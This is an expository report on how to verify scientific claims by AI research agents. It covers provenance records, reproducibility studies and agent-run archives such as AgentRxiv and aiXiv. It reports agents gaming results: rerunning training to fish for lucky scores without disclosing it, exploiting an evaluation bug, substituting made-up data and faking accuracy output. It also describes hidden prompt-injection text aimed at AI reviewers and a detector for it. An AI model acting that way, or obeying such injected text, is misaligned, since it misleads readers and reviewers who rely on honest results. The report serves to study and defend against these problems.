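# Checking scientific claims made by AI agents on open platforms

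## What an agent's scientific claim is and how one can be checked

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, databases and web services. Since 2024, developers have built agents that do research from start to finish. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides that work into six stages: reviewing the literature, finding an idea, preparing the experiment, running it, writing up the findings and assembling a complete paper. Some agents post the result on open websites, where people and other agents can read it, dispute it and build on it.

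Readers on an open platform usually have to accept or reject individual claims rather than whole papers. A claim is a single statement that an author wants readers to accept, such as a measured effect or a theorem, and one paper contains many. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) listed every checkable claim in 60 papers and found 7,300, about 120 per paper.

### From 70% to 78%

Suppose an agent posts a paper whose main claim is that a new training trick raises the accuracy of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, from 70% to 78%. The paper has a table, a chart and a plausible explanation of why the trick works. The agent spent an hour on it. What would a reader need before believing the 78%?

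To check the claim, a reader needs the agent's code and data, including a list of the pictures it held back for testing. A classifier that was trained on the test pictures will do well on them whether or not the trick helps. The reader also needs the number of runs, because training involves random choices and the same code gives a somewhat different accuracy each time. The author can prevent this variation by fixing a seed, a number that sets the random generator's starting point. One run at 78% is much weaker evidence than twenty runs that average 78%.

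Leaving out discarded attempts can make a useless trick look like a large improvement. Suppose accuracy averages about 70%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points between runs, and the agent tries a hundred tricks that have no effect. The highest of a hundred draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best trick will score around 77.5%. An agent that writes up only that run can report nearly all of the eight-point gain without a single false number in the paper. Rerunning that trick with new seeds would bring its score back to about 70%.

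The result also depends on the baseline, the older method that scored 70%. If the agent spent fifty trial runs adjusting the new method's settings and left the old method on its defaults, the eight-point difference may come from that tuning. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) lists baseline tuning, the choice of seeds and failed runs among the things a manuscript may not show.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research-agent systems and found that 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces (step-by-step logs) that a reader would need to repeat a run. Two thirds disclose how they selected the results they report, but this figure is less reliable because a second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on selection only 60% of the time. Agreement on released materials was 90%, so the gap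 between the share releasing code and the share releasing seeds or traces is probably real. The survey did not test whether any of the released code still runs.

### Why the usual signs of trust weaken

Readers rarely check all this for papers by humans either. They judge a paper by how much work it must have taken, how well it reads, who wrote it, and what would happen to the author if the data turned out to be invented. None of these is proof, but each is some evidence when the author is human.

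The biggest change is in how much time and money a paper takes. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), who built an assistant that can go from an idea to a drafted paper, estimate in *The Denario project* that a human paper takes months to years. Scientific American reports that the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, produced a passable machine-learning paper within 15 hours for around $140. Another system, FARS, started on February 12, 2026, and wrote 166 papers in some 417 hours, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). That is one every two and a half hours. A person who spends half a year on a result has presumably asked more than once whether it is real, but FARS could produce a paper without anyone asking that.

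*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that papers written without a language model were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue if their writing was more complex. Language models make complex writing a weaker sign of quality, because anyone can use them to produce it. The paper predicts that editors and reviewers will rely more on the author's pedigree and institution.

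*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how readers decide whether to check a paper. A reader can ignore the paper, trust it, or verify it with effort *c*. Let ρ be the probability that a given author's paper is correct, *V* the value of using a correct result, and *D* the damage from using a wrong one. Verifying beats ignoring when ρ*V* > *c*, and it beats trusting when (1 − ρ)*D* > *c*. Readers therefore verify only authors with ρ between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, this band runs from 0.2 to 0.9. When papers are easier to write, more of them compete for the same hours of attention, which raises *c*. With the same *V* and *D*, the band closes when *c* reaches 2/3, and readers then stop verifying, trusting every author with ρ above 2/3 and ignoring everyone below.

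This model is theoretical and has no data of its own, but Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022). In it, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, compared with 65% when it carried only a junior co-author's. An agent's account may be only a day old, so it fares badly under such a rule even when its work is good. In the model, if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing, the band widens and readers check more authors again.

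The remaining sign is that the author is liable for the claim. A researcher who invents data risks their career, but an agent has no career to lose, and its operator may be anonymous or may never have read the paper. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) takes up a warning from the journal editor Holden Thorp that accepting AI as an author complicates accountability for reasons like these.

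### Records that make a claim legible

If readers can learn less from the author's identity, they have to rely more on the record of the work. Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can see how the author reached a claim and what the claim is based on. It depends on a few kinds of record, all of which the classifier example could include.

An artifact is a stored output of one computational step, such as the cleaned set of pictures, the trained model, the file of predictions or the accuracy table. Provenance is the record of which inputs, tools and steps produced an artifact or a claim. A provenance graph is a diagram of this record that links each artifact back to the artifacts used to make it, with no loops. A reader who doubts the 78% can trace it from the table back to the predictions, then the model, then the training pictures. The agent system ScienceClaw and its publishing platform,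 Infinite, attach this kind of record to what they publish.

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one label in the test set changes the fingerprint. Structured metadata are labelled fields attached to a claim (hypothesis, method, data, tools, results) that people and programs can search and compare. With them, a reader could find every claim on the same test set and see that 78% is an ordinary result.

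All of these are limited to what somebody logged. A provenance graph for the winning trick can be complete and accurate even if the other ninety-nine tricks are in a folder it doesn't cover.

### Five questions

"Verified" is ambiguous for a claim like this one, because it can refer to any of five questions, each of which needs a different kind of check.

| Question | In the example | What can answer it |
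|---|---|---|
| Is the file unaltered? | Are these the test pictures the agent used? | A content hash, stored where the author cannot change it |
| Does the code produce the number? | Does a rerun give 78%? | Running the code |
| Is the experiment sound? | Did both methods get the same tuning? How many tricks failed? | Expert reading of design and code, alternative analyses, replication |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Does one set of pictures justify "improves image classifiers"? | Comparing each claim with its evidence; for a theorem, a proof checker |
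| Is the result new and important? | Has someone published this trick? Does anyone need it? | Literature search, expert judgement, later use |

Reviewers can check an agent's scientific claim in two ways. In text-only review, they judge the research from the written paper alone. In execution-based review, they read and run the code and recompute the numbers. Replication goes further by repeating the study independently, with new runs or new data, to see whether the result recurs.

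Matching a hash is the easiest of these checks to automate but the least informative, because a spreadsheet of invented data also has a valid hash. Rerunning code is difficult. Yue and colleagues built FactReview, an AI system that checks a paper's claims against the literature, the derivations and the code. Of 28 papers with code, it completed at least one experiment for 14 and produced valid evidence about a claim for only 8. A run counted only if its dataset, metric and model all matched those in the claim, so a program that finished without errors on the wrong test set did not count.

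Human research has the same problem. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers and found that data were available for only 24%. Of the 143 papers they could test, 53.6% reproduced precisely.

A number that reproduces may still come from a bad experiment, as *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research* points out. The best evidence on how much the results of different checks diverge comes from SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). When independent analysts took the data of 100 published papers and made their own reasonable choices, 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. When other teams collected new data for 164 papers, 49% of the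 findings replicated, with effects less than half the original size. The measures were only weakly related, so passing one test was a poor guide to passing another. These were social and behavioural studies by people, but there is no obvious reason to expect agents' work to do better on these tests.

FactReview hints at which checks matter most. Its full system marked as supported 6.8% of the claims that annotators had judged flawed or doubtful, compared with 29.6% for a single model call that used the paper and whatever code documentation existed. Much of the gain came from checking the experimental design. Removing that check raised the error rate from 6.8% to 12.7% across all 300 papers, whereas turning off code execution raised it only from 6.5% to 8.0% on the 28 papers that had code. Execution might matter more if more papers came with code that runs.

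Whether a conclusion follows depends partly on its scope. Chen works through an imaginary paper on network scheduling that makes three claims. The first, that the scheduler reduces delay under bursty traffic, is supported, but only on synthetic data. The second, that it preserves throughput when packets go missing, is partly supported because one comparison run failed. The third, that it generalises to real 5G networks, is unsupported because no test of it was submitted. An ordinary abstract could put all three claims in one sentence. Yue and colleagues found a real case in a paper on generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. They ran the code with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and it passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times. The program worked, but the identical descriptions cast doubt on the claim that text controlled the scene.

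Running code can't show that a result is new or important. Chen proposes that conferences run every submission's code before review but leave judgments of novelty and significance to people. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the research systems they examined had a reported method for checking novelty.

### Legible, correct, trusted

A claim can be clear enough to check and still be wrong. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented an agent that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company reported that the agent had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median factor of 1.52 and by 50 times or more for some operations, and it released the kernels publicly. Outsiders tested them and could not confirm the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) recounts that the company then admitted the agent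 had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and in some cases had avoided the correctness check. The code did produce the reported numbers, but the experiment was unsound, and outsiders could discover this because the kernels were public. Sakana AI later introduced a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, saying that existing ones have exploitable loopholes.

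Trust can exist without either of the other two. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint on how AI affects scientific discovery, and economists discussed it widely before any journal had accepted it. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". This preprint had a human author at a famous institution that could investigate.

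Suppose the classifier agent had posted only the 78% figure, from a new account and with no code. Even if the figure were correct, other researchers would have no good reason to build on it.

### How human science divides the work

Peer reviewers assess soundness, inference and novelty, mostly from the text alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers under time pressure often skip the code. Their verdicts are also inconsistent. The same study cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same submissions independently. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). Volunteers have traditionally been the ones to reproduce results, though some social science journals now rerun the analysis before they publish.

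Preprint servers such as arXiv, where submissions are growing fast, make papers public before peer review and leave readers to judge their merits. Kuhle considers this useful even when AI floods the literature, because peer review certifies individual papers but the server preserves dissenting work that a biased reviewer would have filtered out.

All other checking happens through comments after publication. Contestation is a public challenge to a claim that the site records beside it and that calls for an answer, a correction or a withdrawal. This works unevenly in human science. MIT wanted the preprint withdrawn from arXiv, but understood that arXiv accepted such requests only from authors. It directed the author to submit one and, when the author had not done so, asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. If an agent wrote the paper, the author may be an account that nobody runs any more.

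## Tests of agent-written research by experts and hidden faults

Someone who reads only an agent's paper can't tell what the agent left out. To measure how much is missing, researchers have given agents problems that people had already worked on, or compared a full log of each run with the finished paper.

### A method the agents had not seen

The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published. The hidden target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a language model on its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The agents had to come up with an idea, program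 it, run the experiments and write up the results.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs so that they would sometimes get a higher score by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. Running one useless trick often enough can produce a high score by chance, just as trying a hundred useless tricks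 can.

Both agents also wrote at length about methods that did little, and they barely credited earlier work that their reasoning had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer checking them sentence by sentence would have found little to correct.

Before Epoch finished, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", yet it did not mention the method or say it had built on earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, abandoned it after several bad experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Neither model matched the original paper.

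Epoch has used only one target method so far, and the 15% could be quite different for another. The misleading write-ups are harder to attribute to chance, because both of the original models produced them and both of the newer ones produced a different form of them.

### Questions graded by the people who had answered them

Unlike Epoch's agents, which had a score to beat, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had only a research question. The team took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to review the agent's work.

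Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two research questions for six days, using the agent software OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and access to the open web. The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to raise an alarm when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, loses accuracy because new data differ from the old.

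The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they worked poorly, and concluded that looking inside the model gives no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had discarded all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, with more than four days left. It also proposed a detector that uses only the model's outputs, which beat existing methods on artificial data. On real data, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, and the agent didn't test the existing methods there.

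The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and the code to see whether the agents had hidden or misrepresented anything. They found no significant case, although seven of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick. The agents had begun with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. They also supplied code to reproduce their results. In five cases a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the work, made up or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five.

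These papers were fairly honest but still bad science. Rerunning the code would probably have produced the same numbers. The problems were in how the experiments were designed and how conclusions were drawn from the results, and an expert could see most of them in the text.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A weak scaffold (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) is a less likely explanation for the papers' weaknesses. When the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, the agent found a real dataset to work with, but it again ran experiments too small to be conclusive and contributed nothing new.

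In that rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, but when Epoch tested the same model, it repeated runs in search of lucky results and did not disclose this. The difference may come from the goal, since repeating runs can help beat a target score, whereas a paper can report that an idea failed. Neither study tested this explanation, and Kirgis and colleagues were looking for a fairly narrow kind of misconduct. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was close to reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

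### Four faults that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, invented a task so that they could control everything about it. An agent must train a classifier that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the task was new, no model could have memorised the answers. The researchers ran two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2, on the task and looked for four faults.

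Researchers compare methods on standard datasets called benchmarks, and an author can make a method look good by choosing easy ones. Luo and colleagues gave AI agents a list of 20 datasets with meaningless names, in five tiers of difficulty, and asked them to choose four. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest tier when it was also shown the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it wasn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice.

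To detect data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a classifier trained without the test data could score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory had trained on the test data. Even so, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In runs like these, it had replaced the dataset with a sample of it or with made-up data, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither.

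Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure makes the result look best. Luo and colleagues defined two equally good measures, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours, then corrupted the test data so that one of them came out lower. Neither system systematically chose the higher one, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, and both measures in 17 of the 20 runs when they listed the colour measure first. The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than these two measures in 16 of 40 runs.

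Selective reporting was the worst of the four faults. Both systems run many experiments and use an automatic scorer to pick the one to take further. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to make such choices on validation data, set aside for that purpose, and to look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result, and so on down the list. A scorer that ignored test data would have made the same choices as before. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best validation result in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the one with the worst in 49%, up from zero. For Agent Laboratory, the best experiment's share fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and the worst one's rose from 1% to 10%.

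The developers had given the scorer access to the test results, so this could happen without a model deliberately cheating. Any paper from these systems may therefore report a result that was selected because it scored well by chance, and readers of the paper would have no way to tell.

### What an auditor sees with the logs and code

Luo and colleagues then tried to detect the faults with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked the model to identify those that did. The model audited the projects once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

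| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

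With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Detection improved most for leakage, presumably because the code shows which data went into training. The auditor caught twice as many cases of selective reporting when it could compare the results in the paper with all the experiments in the logs.

This is the most direct evidence for publishing run records, since the projects and the auditor stayed the same and only the records changed. Epoch's and Kirgis's findings also depended on records. Without the transcripts, nobody would have known about Sol's reruns. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every paper an AI system produces. Most of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed still come without such traces.

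The 74% figure is probably higher than such an audit would achieve on an open platform. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted them by editing existing projects. For leakage, they also changed the logs to match. The auditor also had rules that specified which fault to look for. But the auditor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

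False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because the auditor flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 in every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so more than three quarters of its flags would be false. That is good enough for choosing which papers to check more closely, but not for rejecting any. An agent that could edit its own logs might also avoid detection altogether, because the method works only if the fault leaves a trace.

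### Models as judges of research

On a busy platform, another model will often be the one reading these records. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside AI review tools. The subagent never accepted a draft, and its final reviews raised many of the experts' main objections, including that six hand-designed statistics can't establish that no advantage exists. But it mixed the serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the subagent's never accepting a draft doesn't show that it can tell good papers from bad ones.

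*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly, on proposals for AI safety research. A model is given two proposals and must predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Fable 5, got 60% of the 92 pairs right, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. A model that guesses on 92 pairs usually scores between 40% and 60%, and every other model scored within that range.

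Some of the errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could move a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs.

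The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it measures how well experts do on the clear cases. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals, all written by a model. At first their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and felt strongly confident, and the benchmark then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources for a considered opinion. The benchmark also treats a researcher's preference as the right answer, and no one has carried out the projects to see which was better.

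Other benchmarks measure research judgement differently. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a ‌post, introduces a benchmark in which models predict how fast papers will gather citations. This needs no expert raters, but it rewards fashionable topics as well as good work. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on their taste in experiments. A model that chooses experiments gets results back and can correct itself, whereas TASTE requires a verdict on a plan that nobody has tried. Reviewing an agent's paper falls between the two, and is closer to choosing experiments if the reviewer can run the code.

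Poor judgement matters more where agents judge each other and where they may learn to cheat from their peers. On Agent AlphaXiv, 936 agents judged each other for twelve weeks.

### Work that a program can score

Agents do far better when a program can measure the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several such successes, including agents that beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a GPU kernel for the protein-folding program AlphaFold that an AI method made over 15% faster than the best human versions. The expert engineers who set the task looked at the kernel and called it "legit". Sakana AI's CUDA kernels also had impressive measured speeds, but the agent had found a flaw in the measuring program.

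Engineering is no longer the weak point either. The agents in Kirgis's study ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU machines on their own, although nine of eleven colleagues had expected them to get stuck on errors. On ordinary research work that needs both engineering and judgement, agents seem to perform somewhere in between. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by the standards Epoch applies to people.

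All of these scores will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

Ding and colleagues trace the pattern to who or what decides whether a result counts. In the success stories they cite, such as programs that search for mathematical constructions and systems that write formal proofs, an automatic checker rejects results that fail. Most research agents have no comparable checker. Of the nine systems in the survey that run the whole research loop without people, seven check their work only by mechanically rerunning it, and an eighth has a check that no outsider has confirmed. The ninth, CAMEO, tested its predictions against physical measurements, but it dates from 2020, before agents built on language models existed. These counts are approximate because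 the survey's two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about released files.

A measurable goal doesn't make a claim safe by itself. Epoch's agents had one, but they ran the measurements and chose which to report, and they used this to pick results that looked good by chance. The reader needs a checker that the agent can't alter and can use only a limited number of times. With such a checker, an agent's claim about the speed of a kernel is fairly easy to trust. A claim of a small improvement on a noisy benchmark is much riskier, and the reader needs to know how many runs the agent made. Claims that a method is new, that it works on untested data, or that no other approach would have succeeded are the riskiest, because no program scores them and current models judge them unreliably.

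## AgentRxiv, aiXiv and Agents4Science: two archives and a conference for AI authors

Almost all journals and conferences do not accept AI as an author. This gives researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did, according to *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the home page of Agents4Science, a conference for AI authors. The conference was one of several attempts in 2025 to give agent-written research its own venue. Two others, AgentRxiv and aiXiv, were archives.

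### AgentRxiv

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a preprint server where agents both write and read the papers. It was released in March 2025 so that agents could build on earlier findings. Each "laboratory" on the server is a copy of Agent Laboratory, a system in which models in the roles of PhD student, postdoc, engineer and professor read the literature, run experiments and write a report. Luo and colleagues later found that Agent Laboratory chose experiments by their test scores.

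When a laboratory uploads a paper, the server extracts the text and some basic metadata, and other laboratories can find the paper immediately, without anyone reviewing it first. To run a search, the server converts the query and the stored papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the papers whose lists are closest to the query's.

To test the idea, Schmidgall and Moor asked one laboratory to improve the score of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The laboratory could change how it prompted the model but not the model itself. It wrote 40 papers, and before each one it read five earlier papers from AgentRxiv and five from arXiv. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems when asked directly and 78.2% with the laboratory's best method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA). SDA makes the model reason along several paths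 and combines the answers using signs of its confidence in each.

A laboratory that couldn't read its own earlier papers levelled off between 73.4% and 73.8%. Three laboratories that worked in parallel and shared their papers reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers and spent $280, compared with $92 for a single laboratory. They averaged 78.7%, while three further runs with a single laboratory averaged 77.4%. That 1.3-point difference is only six or seven questions out of 500, so the case for sharing between laboratories is weaker than the case for letting a laboratory read its own work.

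Some of these gains are probably luck. Schmidgall and Moor counted a new record whenever a method beat the previous best on the test questions. On 500 questions, chance can move a score near 70% by about two points (one standard error), so the best of 40 useless methods could come out around four points ahead, at 74%. The laboratory without access to its earlier papers ended up at about that level. An eight-point gain is harder to explain by chance, and SDA also helped GPT-4o mini on questions that had played no part in choosing the method, such as medical licensing questions, where the model's score rose from 74.9% to 81.6%. But the eight-point gain was for one small model. Averaged over five models, SDA raised the MATH-500 score by only one point, from 82.3% to 83.3%, though the stronger models had less room to improve.

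### Why a higher score doesn't make the papers true

While developing AgentRxiv, Schmidgall and Moor found papers whose results did not match the experiments. Agent Laboratory's repair step, which fixes crashing code, sometimes replaced the core of the method with a placeholder. In other cases the system wrote code that printed realistic progress messages and then used random values to produce an impressive accuracy. The logs of such a run look fine, so only someone who reads the code would notice. Sometimes the code never worked and the model made up the numbers.

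Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the writing stage makes this more likely. Agent Laboratory scores its draft reports against a conference's reviewing criteria and keeps the highest-scoring one. A draft with better results probably scores higher. Schmidgall and Moor therefore checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figures themselves.

The benchmark score can rise even if many of the papers are false. For example, a paper might report that making a model argue against its own answer raises accuracy to 76% because the model then detects arithmetic errors, when the 76% is invented and nobody has tested the explanation. A second agent might read the paper, combine the arguing step with a vote among several answers, and get a real 77%. The archive's best score would then rise, and the false paper would gain a citation from a successful one.

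The score can only show that a method works on those questions. It doesn't test the other papers, or the winning paper's claims about why its method works and whether it is new. Schmidgall and Moor ran the abstracts of their best papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found nothing, but when they read the papers, they judged them to be mainly variations on existing methods. SDA resembles self-consistency, an older technique that samples several chains of reasoning and combines their answers.

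### aiXiv

*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews submissions before adding them to its archive. An agent or a person submits a full paper or a research proposal. A reviewing agent searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for related work, and then comments on the method, novelty, clarity and feasibility. In a more elaborate version, an editor agent identifies the submission's subfields, creates three to five specialist reviewers for each and combines their reports. The author then revises and resubmits the work, and can include a letter answering the reviewers.

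Five language models then vote, and a paper needs three votes to be accepted. The standard is slightly below that of a typical workshop. An accepted paper gets a permanent identifier (a DOI) and appears as "Provisionally Accepted". It can become "Accepted" once enough outside reviewers have assessed it.

Zhang and colleagues report that their system reaches 81% accuracy on papers. They took papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, paired each accepted paper with a rejected one, and had a model pick the better of the two, so guessing would score 50%. They left out papers with average ratings between 5 and 6, where ICLR's own decisions were closest. The 81% therefore measures agreement with ICLR on clear-cut papers written for human reviewers. It doesn't measure how often the system can spot a false result in an agent's paper.

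Scores were lower in a similar test on proposals, which the researchers made by rewriting ICLR papers. They report that GPT-4.1 scored 77% on the 2024 proposals when it could search the literature, but their detailed results list 69.7% with search and 75.1% without it. The best model on the 2025 proposals scored 70%.

The table shows the five voting models' accuracy on pairs of ICLR papers when they used literature search, alongside their votes on ten papers by The AI Scientist.

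| Voting model | Correct on 2024 pairs | Correct on 2025 pairs | Original papers accepted | Revised papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.7% | 79.8% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.3% | 71.8% | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.4% | 70.6% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 56.4% | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Majority vote | | | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

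Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model on the pairs, rejected every paper. DeepSeek V3 accepted every revised one, so a revised paper needed two more votes from the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only two, so at least five of the seven papers that passed needed the vote of GPT-4o, which had done little better than guessing. The result depended heavily on which models were on the panel, even though a majority vote is supposed to protect against the bias of any single model.

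It is also unclear how much the papers improved. When Zhang and colleagues asked two models to compare the old and new versions, the models preferred the new one in 90% and 95% of comparisons. Both figures rose to 100% when the author's letter was attached. The letter doesn't change the experiments, but the judge can tell from it which version is supposed to be better. Kirgis's agents had also revised after AI reviews, mostly by adding caveats.

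Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists*, provide a more realistic test of AI reviewers. Their similar server, AiraXiv, handled submissions to a 2025 conference on AI scientists. Three AI reviewers scored each of 114 papers, 82 of them AI-generated, and a human expert decided whether to accept it. The experts accepted 31.7% of the AI-generated papers and 50% of the human ones. The AI reviewers scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 78% of the time. That is close to aiXiv's figure, even though Pan and colleagues did not remove the borderline papers. However, if the experts saw the AI scores before deciding, the agreement is partly circular.

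### Hidden instructions to the reviewer

An author can also cheat an AI reviewer directly through prompt injection, for example by hiding the instruction "give a positive review only" in white text that people won't see. aiXiv's defence first extracts the PDF's text, fonts, colours and character codes. A quick scan looks for known phrases, white text and invisible characters, and a language model then examines whatever the scan flags, including text in other languages. The system then classifies the attack and calculates a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the paper before the reviewers see it.

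Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on 105 papers, 36 of which they had tampered with. It classified 89 of the 105 papers (84.8%) correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would have scored 66%. The 84.8% figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. On a set of suspicious real-world papers, the defence's accuracy was 87.9%.

False alarms would matter a lot if few authors cheat. Agents4Science scanned all 253 papers it reviewed and found attempts to manipulate the reviewers in two. A detector that was wrong about 15% of the time would misjudge around 38 of 253 papers.

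### Agents4Science

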